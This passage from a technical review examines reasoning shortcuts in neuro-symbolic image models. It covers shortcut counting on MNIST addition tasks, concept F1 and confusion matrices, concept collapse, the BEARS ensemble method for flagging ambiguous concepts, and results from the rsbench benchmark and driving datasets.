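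The one-to-one column can mislead. By default, the verification algorithm reports a task as shortcut-free if no other one-to-one reading fits, but a neural network can read two different digits as the same one. MNIST-Half, which trains on 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, passes the one-to-one check. But a network can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 and still get all four sums right. The paper also assumes that the network can output only the digits 0 to 4. An ordinary digit classifier can output 0 to 9, which by the same arithmetic raises the number of shortcuts from two to five. A check should cover every output the real network can produce.

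The figures for the larger tasks provide little information about the real datasets. The search stopped after 10,000 solutions, so its short running time on these tasks partly reflects how quickly it reached that limit. The team also replaced the training data for the four tasks at the bottom of the table with between two and eight hand-made examples. More examples can only remove shortcuts, so a count of zero would have held for the full data, but the full data may have fewer than 10,000.

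The algorithm repaired six of the eight tasks, but this is less encouraging than it sounds. For BDD-OIA and Kandinsky, it had to fix every reading, which amounts to specifying all the concepts by hand. The two failures are also puzzling. The paper attributes the SDD-OIA failure to weak rules, but each round fixes a reading that was still open, so 21 rounds should have been enough, and the team allowed 100. Perhaps the program they ran differed from the published algorithm.

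### How much label error reveals about concept error

The count applies to models that fit the labels perfectly. Learning theorists have tried to say something about imperfect ones by relating the error on labels to the error on concepts. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, define the shortcut risk as

R = (expected loss on the concepts) − (training loss on the labels)

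A model with a large R predicts labels much better than it predicts concepts. The complexity of the rules, D, is the average number of concept combinations that contradict the label. With C combinations in total, C − D is the average number that remain possible once the label is known. For MNIST-Addition with all pairs equally common, C − D is 6.7 out of 100. The name "complexity" is slightly confusing, since a high value means that the rules leave little room for shortcuts.

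Because of the infinite concept loss mentioned earlier, R has no upper limit for an unrestricted network. Yang and colleagues therefore consider networks that are never too confident. If the highest probability that a network gives to any combination is at most η times the lowest, the expected risk satisfies

R ≤ ½ ln(C − D) + ln η + ½ ln C

The bound falls as the rules exclude more combinations, as it should, but it is too loose to certify a model. With η = 100, the network can't assign any pair of digits a probability above about 50%. For MNIST-Addition, the bound is then about 7.9, whereas guessing uniformly among the 100 pairs gives a concept loss of only 4.6.

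Their other bound assumes that a pretrained network gives every wrong combination a probability of at most ε. With 100 combinations and ε = 0.001, the correct one must have a probability of at least 0.901. The assumption alone therefore limits the concept loss to about 0.10, while the theorem gives a weaker limit of about 0.95. A developer would need annotated concepts to check the assumption.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on six versions of MNIST-Addition, each with 30,000 training examples, in which C − D ranged from 7.4 to 8.8. From the easiest version to the hardest, digit accuracy fell from 34% to 9% for the Semantic Loss and from 39% to 7% for Logic Tensor Networks. DeepProbLog's accuracy rose from 23% to 53% on the third version before falling to 3%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The trend broadly fits the theory, but results often varied by more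 than 20 percentage points between runs. Many models also got the sums wrong, so their poor digit accuracy partly reflects failed training.

D also misses how examples constrain one another, which the count captures. These constraints remove shortcuts, as when the same 4 appears in two sums, but D measures each example separately. With one network reading both digits, the four sums of even digits allow five shortcuts and the complete data allows none. Yet C − D is 8 for the four sums, not far above the 6.7 for complete data.

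Wang and colleagues' 2023 result does use such a link, through inputs that repeat a single concept. It requires these inputs to all have different labels, which a developer can check quickly. Addition and three-bit XOR meet this condition, but two-bit XOR does not.

A simplified argument shows where the bound comes from. Suppose a network reads a fraction p of all 3s as 8s. If the two images in a pair are chosen independently, it misreads both 3s in this way with probability p², and gives 16 instead of 6. If pairs of 3s make up a fraction q of the data, the label error is at least qp², and so

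p ≤ √(label error / q)

If all 100 pairs are equally common, q is 0.01. A label error of 0.01% then guarantees that the network reads at most 10% of 3s as 8s, but a label error of 1% guarantees nothing. The bound is very cautious, since a network that read every 3 as an 8 would get all 19 pairs that contain a 3 wrong. If pairs of 3s never occur, q is 0 and the argument gives no bound.

Yang and colleagues' bounds concern the average loss on the training distribution, so they give no guarantee for combinations that never occur in that distribution. Wang and colleagues' bound instead limits how often the network misreads individual digits. If the network reads each image separately and misreads at most 1% of the images of each digit, it gets both digits right in at least 98% of pairs, including pairs it never saw in training. The guarantee also holds for a new rule such as multiplication, but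 not for unfamiliar handwriting.

He and Li's requirement of a single solution can be checked by counting solutions. The four sums have six, so no amount of data from the same four pairs can guarantee the right concepts. If a network reads both digits jointly, even one missing pair leaves more than one solution, because the training labels don't constrain its prediction for that pair.

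## Measuring what the concepts mean on familiar data

Counting shortcuts shows what a network could learn from a task, but finding out what a particular network learned requires comparing its predicted concepts with the true ones. This is easiest to do first on data like the training data. The standard measures need inputs with human-annotated concepts, although the model doesn't have to train on those annotations.

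### Concept F1

Concept accuracy can mislead when a concept is rare. Suppose an auditor annotates 100 frames for the driving model. Of these, 60 have neither a pedestrian nor a red light, 25 have only a red light, 10 have only a pedestrian and 5 have both. The faulty network predicts a red light in all 40 frames that have a pedestrian, a red light or both, and never predicts a pedestrian.

| Concept | Correct detections | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy | F1 |
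|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 30 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 86% |
| Pedestrian | 0 | 0 | 15 | 85% | 0% |

The network never detects a pedestrian, yet it is right about pedestrians in 85% of frames because most frames have none. The F1 score ignores the frames in which the network correctly predicts that a concept is absent:

F1 = 2 × correct detections / (2 × correct detections + false alarms + misses)

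For a concept with several values, such as a digit, an auditor can calculate F1 for each value and take the mean, called the macro average. Marconato and colleagues reported their 2023 results this way for both labels and concepts. They suggest that a concept F1 below roughly 95% usually indicates a shortcut.

That threshold only makes sense where a well-trained network would score close to 100%, as it would on handwritten digits. Scores for individual concepts are also more useful than the mean, which can hide a serious fault. If a driving model with 21 concepts never detected pedestrians but was perfect on the other 20, its mean concept F1 would be 95.2%.

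### Reading a confusion matrix

F1 shows that a concept is wrong but not what the network has confused it with. A confusion matrix has a row for each true value and a column for each predicted one. The entry in row i and column j is

M(i, j) = (inputs with true value i that the network reads as j) / (inputs with true value i)

A perfect network has 100% everywhere on the diagonal and 0% elsewhere. MNIST-Half, which trains on 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4, has a shortcut that produces this matrix:

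| True digit | Read as 0 | Read as 1 | Read as 2 | Read as 3 | Read as 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The network has swapped 2 and 3, so two large entries mirror each other across the diagonal. It has also merged 2 with 4, so their large entries are in the same column. The column for 4 is empty because the network never predicts that digit.

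Mergers are harder to fix than swaps. If a network had only swapped two values, a developer who noticed could fix it by renaming the outputs. Renaming can't undo a merger, because the network's output no longer distinguishes a 2 from a 4.

Separate confusion matrices for each concept can hide a confusion between two concepts. For the faulty driving model, the matrix for "red light" shows some false alarms and the matrix for "pedestrian" shows only misses, but neither shows that these errors are connected. A single matrix with whole combinations of concepts as rows and columns, as Marconato and colleagues used for BDD-OIA, is better. The row for "pedestrian only" then has its entry in the column for "red light only", which shows that the model mistakes pedestrians for red lights.

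### Concept collapse

rsbench includes a measure of how far a network merges concepts, called concept collapse:

collapse = 1 − p / m

Here m is the number of true values or combinations in the test data, and p is the number of different ones the network predicts. In the MNIST-Half example, the network uses four of the five digits, so collapse is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. The faulty driving model maps four combinations of pedestrian and red light to two, so collapse is 0.5.

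A network can have low collapse and still get the concepts wrong. One that flips both bits in XOR still uses every combination, so its collapse is 0 even though it gets every bit wrong. Stray errors can also distort the measure if p includes every value the network predicts even once. A network that reads nearly all its digits as 3, 5 or 7 could have a collapse of 0 if it predicted each of the other digits once by accident.

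A larger example is MNIST-EvenOdd, the task that much of the evidence in this field comes from. It combines the four sums of even digits from earlier with four sums of odd digits: 1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10 and 3 + 9 = 12. The second row of this table shows a shortcut for this task from the *rsbench* website, and the third row shows another that follows from the same equations.

| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Collapse |
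|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Shortcut with five digits | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut with three digits | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0.7 |

Both shortcuts get all eight sums right and all ten digits wrong, so both have a label accuracy of 100% and a concept F1 of 0. Only the collapse measure and the confusion matrix distinguish them.

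### How many examples to annotate

An audit can be much smaller than a training set because shortcuts are systematic, which makes them fairly easy to catch. A network that has learned to classify 4s as 7s will misclassify nearly every 4, so a few annotated 4s will reveal the error. Partial confusions take more examples to detect. If the network misclassifies a fraction p of the images of some value, the chance that it makes no errors on n random images of that value is (1 − p)ⁿ.

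| Share of images misread | Examples needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers apply to each value, so an auditor who wants to catch misreading rates of 10% or more needs about 290 digits in total. If the network processes both images together, its reading of one digit may depend on the other. The auditor then needs 29 examples of each ordered pair, or 464 for the 16 pairs in MNIST-EvenOdd.

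Rare concepts are the main expense. The concept counts that Marconato and colleagues reproduce for BDD-OIA include only 163 frames with a person. If those counts cover all 22,924 frames, people appear in about one frame in 141, and an auditor would have to look through roughly 4,100 random frames to find 29 of them. (The counts may contain mistakes. They list 5,255 frames with a rider and only 233 with a car, which is hard to believe of ordinary road footage.)

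Searching only the frames labelled "stop" would be quicker, because those are the frames where the rules allow pedestrians and red lights to be confused. It would be a mistake to search only where the network predicts a pedestrian, because the faulty network never predicts one.

Counting shortcuts first can reduce the work further. In MNIST-EvenOdd, one number determines how a network using a shortcut reads all the even digits, and another determines how it reads the odd ones. If a network reads each image separately and gets every sum right, an auditor who finds that it reads 4s and 9s correctly can infer that it reads the other eight digits correctly too. The inference fails if the network gets some sums wrong, which happens often enough that checking every digit seems worth the small effort.

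### The gap on handwritten digits

Marconato and colleagues trained all three architectures on MNIST-EvenOdd in 2023, with 6,720 examples and one network reading both digits. These are the average F1 scores over ten runs, without any remedy for shortcuts:

| Architecture | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 ± 4.6 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.3 ± 0.2 | 0.2 ± 0.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 ± 0.2 | 0.3 ± 0.1 |

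The test set has 960 examples of the same 16 ordered pairs as the training set. *rsbench* keeps the other 84 pairs in a separate set of 5,040 examples. The networks therefore misread nearly every digit in pairs they had trained on, and a developer who checked only the labels would have found two of the three architectures satisfactory.

Sharing one network didn't prevent shortcuts here, as it had with all 100 pairs, because none of the eight sums contains a repeated digit.

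The confusion matrices show that DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks used only three digits in the runs with the best label scores. Two of the 35 possible shortcuts use only three digits, one with 3, 5 and 7 and the other with 2, 4 and 6.

This also suggests that training favours some shortcuts over the intended reading, perhaps because sorting images into three groups is easier for a network than sorting them into ten. Choosing at random among the six possible readings for the even digits and the six for the odd ones would get about a sixth of the digits right on average. Logic Tensor Networks got almost none right in any of the ten runs, which would happen by chance less than 3% of the time.

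Another problem with the Semantic Loss is that it predicts the label with a separate neural layer, and in its confusion matrix the predicted digits don't always add up correctly. An auditor can check for this without annotations by applying the rules to the predicted concepts and comparing the result with the predicted label. A mismatch means that the model's concepts don't explain its answer. The check can't rule out shortcuts, though, because DeepProbLog derives its labels from its concepts and would pass with any shortcut.

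### The gap on real driving scenes

BDD-OIA is a harder test because its images are real and its concepts are difficult to recognise. The model uses 21 concepts to predict which of four actions are possible (moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right). Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog, the only one of the three architectures that guarantees predictions consistent with the rules. A pretrained vision network converted each frame into 2,048 numbers, and a smaller network predicted the concepts from these. They trained on about 16,000 frames and tested on about 4,500.

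| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 ± 0.1 | 39.4 ± 6.2 |
| DeepProbLog with entropy penalty | 72.1 ± 0.1 | 48.1 ± 0.3 |
| DeepProbLog with concept supervision | 68.2 ± 0.2 | 60.5 ± 0.1 |
| DeepProbLog with both | 68.3 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 0.1 |
| Concepts trained alone, then rules applied | 64.8 ± 0.2 | 60.3 ± 0.1 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 ± 0.1 | 62.1 ± 0.1 |

The entropy penalty encourages the network to use all values of a concept equally often. CBM-AUC, a model by Sawada and Nakamura, learns the 21 concepts alongside some unnamed ones and combines them with a linear layer rather than with the rules.

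Models trained directly on the concept annotations reach a concept score of only 60 to 62, so much of the shortfall between 39.4 and a perfect 100 must come from hard images, poor annotations or limits of the network. The gap relevant to shortcuts is the 21 points or so between 39.4 and about 60, which represent what the network could have learned about the concepts but didn't learn from the labels. An auditor of any realistic task needs a similar baseline, because either a shortcut or poor vision can cause a low concept score.

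DeepProbLog's label score varied by only 0.1 across ten runs, while its concept score varied by 6.2. The runs predicted the actions about equally well but used concepts of quite different quality, as one would expect if the labels don't determine the concepts.

The team computed confusion matrices on the training set. For some actions, plain DeepProbLog mapped every true combination of concepts to a single predicted one. Concept supervision moved the predictions much closer to the diagonal, except for turning left.

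That exception was a fault in the data. The rules allow a left turn only if at least one of three concepts is present, one of which is a green light for turning left. In many frames labelled as allowing a left turn, the annotators had marked all three as absent. A network that reproduces those annotations must get the action wrong. All versions of DeepProbLog ended up predicting that these concepts were absent. Anyone who audits a model against annotations should therefore first check that applying the rules to the annotations gives the recorded labels.

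### Whether shortcuts harm accuracy on familiar data

Published claims about whether reasoning shortcuts harm performance on in-distribution data appear to conflict. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) write that shortcuts compromise generalisation both in and out of distribution, citing Wang and colleagues for the in-distribution claim. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues state that wrong concepts cause no drop in label accuracy on in-distribution data.

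The overview's statement follows from its definition, because an exact shortcut gives the right label for every combination in the support. The concepts can still be wrong on familiar data, so the other statement is also true if "generalisation" includes the concepts.

Under the 2023 definition, a shortcut only has to fit the training set, so label accuracy can still fall. If that set is as small as the one containing only 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, the network can mislabel familiar data until it is trained on more examples that correct the errors.

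This can't explain DeepProbLog's label score of 85.1 on MNIST-EvenOdd, because the training set contained all 16 pairs, with hundreds of examples of each. The likely cause is imperfect optimisation. Training often settled on a reading of the digits that wasn't one of the 36 that give perfect sums. Suppose a network reads 2, 4, 6 and 8 all as 5, and 0 as 1. It gets three of the four even sums right but gives 10 instead of 12 for 4 + 8. If it also gets all the odd sums right, its label F1 is 85.2. The close match with the reported average may be a coincidence, since individual runs varied, but the example shows how a single wrong sum could produce a score in that range.

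Strictly speaking, such a network doesn't have a reasoning shortcut, because other networks fit the labels better. But its concepts are just as useless, and it may be close to an exact shortcut. Better optimisation could raise its label score to 100 while leaving its concept score at 0.

Interference between training objectives can also lower the label score. When Marconato and colleagues added concept supervision on BDD-OIA, label F1 fell from 71.4 to 68.2 as concept F1 rose from 39.4 to 60.5. Some remedies also lowered label scores on MNIST-EvenOdd. In these cases, a developer who chose between the models by label score on familiar data would have picked the one with worse concepts.

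The poor annotations for turning left explain part of this trade-off on BDD-OIA, since no network could satisfy both the annotations and the labels there. The rules may explain some of the rest, because they force every action to follow from 21 concepts, so errors in recognising those concepts carry over to the label. CBM-AUC had both good concepts and a label score of 70.8, but it could use additional concepts and didn't have to follow the rules.

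A developer can usually tell these cases apart. If the label score is low even on the training data, poor optimisation is the most likely cause, and retraining from other starting points may help. If the label score recovers when the developer removes an extra objective, the objectives were interfering. If the score is high on training data and low on new data from the same distribution, the training set was probably too small. An exact shortcut produces none of these symptoms, so finding one requires concept annotations.

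### Using disagreement to find ambiguous concepts

When annotations are too expensive, a developer can still try to identify which concepts the labels leave undetermined. BEARS ("BE Aware of Reasoning Shortcuts") does this by training an ensemble of concept extractors and averaging their predictions. Each extractor must predict the labels accurately, but training encourages the extractors to differ in the concepts they predict. Their predictions should therefore match for concepts that the labels determine and vary for ambiguous ones.

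In MNIST-Half, for example, three readings fit the four training sums if the network can output only the digits 0 to 4. An ideal ensemble would contain all three.

| Image | Intended reading | First shortcut | Second shortcut | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 with certainty |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 with certainty |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | one third each for 2, 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | one third each for 1, 2 and 3 |
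| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | one third each for 2, 3 and 4 |

A user who saw these probabilities would know to trust the network on 0 and 1 but not on the other digits. Any one of the three extractors alone would have classified all five digits with full confidence.

Marconato and colleagues set three requirements for a predictor that is aware of its shortcuts. It should be confident about concepts unaffected by shortcuts and uncertain about the rest, predict labels accurately, and work without expensive concept annotations. They turn these requirements into the optimisation problem of finding the extractor whose concept predictions have the highest entropy among all extractors that predict the labels well. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. It is 0 when one digit has all the probability and ln 3, or about 1.1, when three digits share it equally.

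Solving this directly would require the true concepts, so they prove that an ensemble can achieve the same result. Under the usual assumptions about recoverable concepts and unique labels, any concept distribution that predicts the labels perfectly is a weighted mixture of deterministic remappings that also do so. A large enough ensemble can reproduce the highest-entropy mixture, and it needs at most as many members as there are such remappings.

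The way to reach high entropy follows from a standard identity:

entropy of the average = average divergence of the members from the average + average entropy of the members

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. If one extractor is certain of "red light" and another is certain of "pedestrian", each has an entropy of 0 but a divergence of ln 2 from their average, so the average has an entropy of ln 2. BEARS can therefore make the ensemble uncertain by making its members disagree, even if each is confident.

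### Why one ordinary network cannot do this

As the XOR example showed, an extractor that predicts each concept independently has to become overconfident to fit the labels. If it gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each, "stop" gets only 0.75. Training a single network of this kind to be uncertain would be simpler, but it would then fit the labels less well.

An ensemble avoids this if it averages whole combinations of concepts. With half its weight on "red light only" and half on "pedestrian only", it gives each concept a probability of 0.5 and "stop" a probability of 1. Averaging each concept separately would bring the problem back. In MNIST-Half, all three extractors get a sum of 5 for a 2 and a 3, but if we average their readings of each digit and treat the digits as independent, only three of the nine equally likely pairs add up to 5.

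A diffusion model is an alternative to ensembles, and the overview by Marconato and colleagues includes it among its awareness strategies. It generates the concepts in several steps, and each step can depend on the values already chosen. For two bits whose XOR is 1, it could choose the first bit at random and then set the second to the opposite value. That gives 01 and 10 a probability of 0.5 each and never produces a wrong label.

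### How far to trust the uncertainty

An ensemble can improve calibration and still be poorly calibrated. In 40 of the 100 annotated frames, the faulty driving model gave "red light" a probability of 1 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0. Only 30 of those 40 frames had a red light, and 15 had a pedestrian. If we add a second extractor that calls everything a pedestrian and weight the two equally, the probability of "pedestrian" in those frames rises to 0.5, which is closer to the actual frequency of 0.375 but still too high.

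| In the 40 "stop" frames | Actual frequency | Single model | Error | Ensemble | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 75% | 100% | 25 points | 50% | 25 points |
| Pedestrian | 37.5% | 0% | 37.5 points | 50% | 12.5 points |

The average error falls from about 31 points to 19, which is still far from calibrated. The ensemble's 50% comes from two extractors disagreeing and is unrelated to how often pedestrians appear on the road. Such a number is best treated as a warning about the concept, not as an estimate of risk.

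Marconato and colleagues tested BEARS with three architectures on four datasets, including real driving scenes. They report that the standard architectures were overconfident about concepts affected by shortcuts, and that BEARS improved on existing methods for calibrating uncertainty. Measuring calibration requires annotated concepts, so a developer without them can use BEARS on a new task but can't check how well it works there.

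Agreement within an ensemble is weaker evidence than disagreement. If two accurate extractors disagree about a concept, at least one of them is wrong, though the labels don't show which. If they all agree, they may have learned the same shortcut. On MNIST-EvenOdd, ordinary training repeatedly produced networks that read almost no digits correctly. Training several networks from different starting points is therefore not enough, and BEARS has to train its members to differ. A small ensemble can also miss most of the possible remappings. The guarantee may require as many members as there are remappings that fit, and for BDD-OIA a solver stopped counting shortcuts at 10,000.

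The uncertainty also describes the task more than any one network. Even if a developer's network happens to read every digit in MNIST-Half correctly, BEARS is still meant to produce an ensemble that is uncertain about 2, 3 and 4, because the labels alone aren't enough to identify that network as the right one. Ordinary difficulties such as blur can also raise the uncertainty, and annotating more frames with the same concept wouldn't remove that extra uncertainty.

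Perhaps the best use of an ensemble is to decide what to annotate. Marconato and colleagues use the uncertainty from BEARS to choose examples for concept annotation, so correcting a shortcut takes less annotation. An auditor looking for faults could likewise begin with the concepts on which the extractors disagree most. To estimate concept F1, however, the auditor still needs a random sample, because F1 measured on the frames with the most disagreement would be too low.

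## Testing a model on new combinations and new rules

Concept scores on familiar data show which concepts a network confuses, but not how much the confusion will hurt its performance on other inputs or under other rules. Measuring that requires test sets that differ from the training data in a known way, and a prediction of which inputs the network will get wrong.

MNIST-Half is small enough to work through by hand. Its training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The developer first lists these combinations, because any other pair is new to the model. Suppose the network has learned the shortcut shown in the earlier confusion matrix and reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3.

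### Changing one thing at a time

To test new combinations, the developer uses the 11 unordered pairs of the digits 0 to 4 that were missing from training. The images should be new but come from the same collection as the training images, and every digit should have appeared in training. Otherwise the test would also measure how well the network recognises unfamiliar handwriting or digits.

To test a new rule, the developer keeps the familiar pairs and replaces addition with another operation, without retraining the network. This takes little work because the network's digit predictions stay the same and only the labels change. The Semantic Loss uses a separate label layer that has learned only addition, so the developer has to apply the new rule directly to the predicted digits.

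To test a model on a new appearance, the developer keeps the pairs and the rule but takes the images from another collection. For MNIST, researchers often use USPS, a set of handwritten digits from envelopes in the US mail.

### Predicting which inputs will fail

The confusion matrix gives a prediction before the developer runs any of these tests. If the network reads each image separately, the entries M of the matrix give the probability that it gets the right sum for digits i and j:

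P(i, j) = Σ M(i, k) · M(j, l), over all k and l with k + l = i + j

A clean shortcut has a single entry of 100% in each row of the matrix, so the prediction is simply right or wrong. It also includes the particular wrong answer:

| New pair | 0+2 | 0+3 | 0+4 | 1+1 | 1+2 | 1+3 | 1+4 | 2+2 | 3+3 | 3+4 | 4+4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sum | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
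| Predicted answer | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The network should get only 1 + 1 right. The specific wrong answers are better evidence than the score of 1 out of 11, because many faults could produce a low score, but few would make a model answer 3 for 0 + 2 and 6 for 2 + 2.

We can do the same for new rules on the four training pairs:

| Training pair | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 |
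|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct product | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Predicted product | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Correct difference (second minus first) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Predicted difference | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Multiplication exposes the shortcut on one pair of digits, and subtraction exposes it on two. The network gets the product of 2 and 3 right because it has swapped these digits, and multiplication, like addition, gives the same result in either order. A developer should therefore choose a new rule that treats the confused concepts differently.

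The last step is to train the same architecture on the same training pairs, but with the digits annotated. If this second model gets the new pairs right, the original model failed because the labels left the digits undetermined. If it also fails on the new pairs, ambiguous labels can't be the whole explanation. The second model is also a baseline for the size of the drop, as concept supervision was for the concept scores on BDD-OIA.

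### The tasks in rsbench

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) provide eight tasks for tests of this kind in *A Benchmark Suite for Systematically Evaluating Reasoning Shortcuts*, a retitled version of their rsbench paper.

| Task | Input | What the model predicts | Training examples | Test examples | Out-of-distribution examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Math | Several digits | Results of a system of equations | adjustable | adjustable | adjustable |
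| MNIST-Half | Two digits | Sum | 2,940 | 420 | 1,080 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Two digits | Sum | 6,720 | 960 | 5,040 |
| MNIST-Logic | Images of 0s and 1s | Whether a logical formula holds | adjustable | adjustable | adjustable |
| Kandinsky | Three pictures of three coloured shapes | Whether the pictures share a pattern | 4,000 | 1,000 | none |
| CLE4EVR | Rendered 3D objects | Whether two objects match in colour and shape | adjustable | adjustable | adjustable |
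| BDD-OIA | Real dashcam frames | Permitted driving actions | 16,082 | 4,572 | none |
| SDD-OIA | Rendered traffic scenes | Permitted driving actions | 6,820 | 1,464 | 1,000 |

For the adjustable tasks, the user lists the concept combinations allowed in training, and a generator puts the others in the out-of-distribution set. In the Kandinsky task, unlike the digit tasks, a network may confuse colour with form. Pictures match if they have either the same number of shapes sharing a colour or the same number sharing a form, so the network may predict "red" for squares and still find the pattern.

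SDD-OIA copies the concepts and rules of BDD-OIA but replaces the photographs with rendered scenes. Its generator first chooses the actions, then a set of concepts that permits them, and finally places objects so that the camera can see every concept. Its out-of-distribution set implements the ambulance example, so it tests a new rule and not new combinations. (The printed formula applies both the old and the new rule outside emergencies, which is presumably a misprint.)

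### Results for five models

Bortolotti and colleagues trained five models on three of the tasks. Two of them, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, are neuro-symbolic. A third, a concept-bottleneck model, also predicts concepts, but it learns a linear layer to turn them into labels. The other two, an ordinary neural network and a small classifier on top of CLIP, predict labels with no explicit concepts. CLIP is a large network already trained to match images with captions.

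Only the concept-bottleneck model received concept annotations, and only for some concepts. It had 100 annotated examples on MNIST-EvenOdd, 20 on Kandinsky and about 700 on SDD-OIA. These are the F1 scores over ten runs, in per cent:

| Model | EvenOdd, label | EvenOdd, concept | Kandinsky, label | Kandinsky, concept | SDD-OIA, label | SDD-OIA, concept | SDD-OIA, label under new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
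| DeepProbLog | 94 ± 4 | 6 ± 8 | 87 ± 15 | 25 ± 9 | 80 ± 1 | 49 ± 3 | 62 ± 9 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 66 ± 10 | 5 ± 6 | 77 ± 9 | 35 ± 4 | 82 ± 4 | 46 ± 4 | 72 ± 6 |
| Concept-bottleneck | 89 ± 13 | 44 ± 7 | 36 ± 4 | 59 ± 1 | 60 ± 12 | 61 ± 4 | 45 ± 5 |
| Neural network | 57 ± 38 | 7 ± 3 | 72 ± 8 | 33 ± 1 | 93 ± 18 | 44 ± 2 | 47 ± 19 |
| CLIP | 62 ± 14 | 4 ± 1 | 99 ± 1 | 32 ± 1 | 90 ± 9 | 43 ± 4 | 81 ± 6 |

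On all three tasks, at least one model predicted the labels well despite having poor concepts. The concept-bottleneck model had the best concepts on every task, but its linear layer was too simple for the Kandinsky and driving rules, so it had the lowest label scores on those two tasks.

Bortolotti and colleagues also ran three of the models on versions of the two remaining tasks with adjustable digits. On MNIST-Logic, the label was the XOR of four bits, and a separate network read each bit. DeepProbLog got 99% of the labels right but only 51% of the bits, about what one would expect if the reading were picked at random from those that fit the labels. Flipping an even number of the four bits preserves the label, so eight readings fit. Six of them flip two bits, one flips all four and one flips none, so on average half the bits are right.

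On MNIST-Math, the models had to judge whether one equation with a sum and another with a product were true. DeepProbLog got 80% of the labels right but only 11% of the digits, barely better than guessing. A network that read every digit as 4 would always judge both equations true, so it would get every false equation wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that a network could solve the task this way, which can't be right.

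Although rsbench provides thousands of new digit pairs, Bortolotti and colleagues report out-of-distribution scores only for SDD-OIA. Their results therefore do not directly show how accuracy changes on new combinations.

### Whether the drop follows concept quality

Every model in the driving experiment had poor concepts, and every model lost accuracy when the rule changed. So far this is what the theory predicts. But the size of the loss doesn't follow the concept scores:

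| Model | Concept F1 | Loss under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-bottleneck | 61 | 15 points |
| DeepProbLog | 49 | 18 points |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 46 | 10 points |
| Neural network | 44 | 46 points |
| CLIP | 43 | 9 points |

The neural network fits the expected pattern, with poor concepts and a large loss. CLIP has the lowest concept score and the smallest loss. Between the two neuro-symbolic models, the one with slightly better concepts had the larger loss, though neither difference is much larger than the variation between runs.

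This experiment isn't well suited to measuring the effect of concept quality, so its results don't show that concept quality is unimportant. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks use explicit rules, so a developer can give them the emergency rule. The other three models have no place to put a rule, and Bortolotti and colleagues don't explain how these models learned about the change. If the models didn't learn about it, their scores depend partly on how often the old and new rules require the same action, and CLIP's score of 81 may not show any ability to adapt.

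The concept scores of the neural network and CLIP are also hard to compare with the others. Bortolotti and colleagues estimated those two models' scores with TCAV, which trains a linear classifier on a network's internal activations to look for each concept. They warn that TCAV is not always reliable and can underestimate how well a network represents concepts.

Even for the neuro-symbolic models, a mean over 21 concepts can hide confusions between red lights and other reasons to stop, and the ambulance rule mostly depends on telling these apart. Applying the new rule to each row of the confusion matrix would have given a prediction for every kind of scene, as in the MNIST-Half example. Testing a DeepProbLog model with full concept supervision would have shown how much of the loss remains when the concepts are better. Without these two checks, the experiment shows that accurate models can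 fail under a new rule but provides only weak evidence about why.

### A rule that models satisfy without learning it

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) make a cleaner comparison in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They trained a digit classifier on MNIST after removing the labels from all images of a 6. In place of these labels, they gave the classifier the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down.

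A model can obey this rule either by learning what a 6 looks like or by never reading an upside-down image as a 9, in which case the rule never applies. Li and colleagues measured how often each method satisfied the rule on images of a 6, and how often it did so by recognising the 6. They then tested the same classifiers on USPS, where the digits look different but the rule is the same.

| Method | Accuracy, MNIST | Rule satisfied, MNIST | 6s recognised, MNIST | Accuracy, USPS | 6s recognised, USPS |
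|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, no rule | 89.4% | 27.4% | 0% | 75.4% | 0% |
| Semantic Loss | 85.5% | 97.0% | 0% | 48.7% | 0% |
| DeepProbLog | 88.0% | 78.0% | 0% | 25.6% | 0% |
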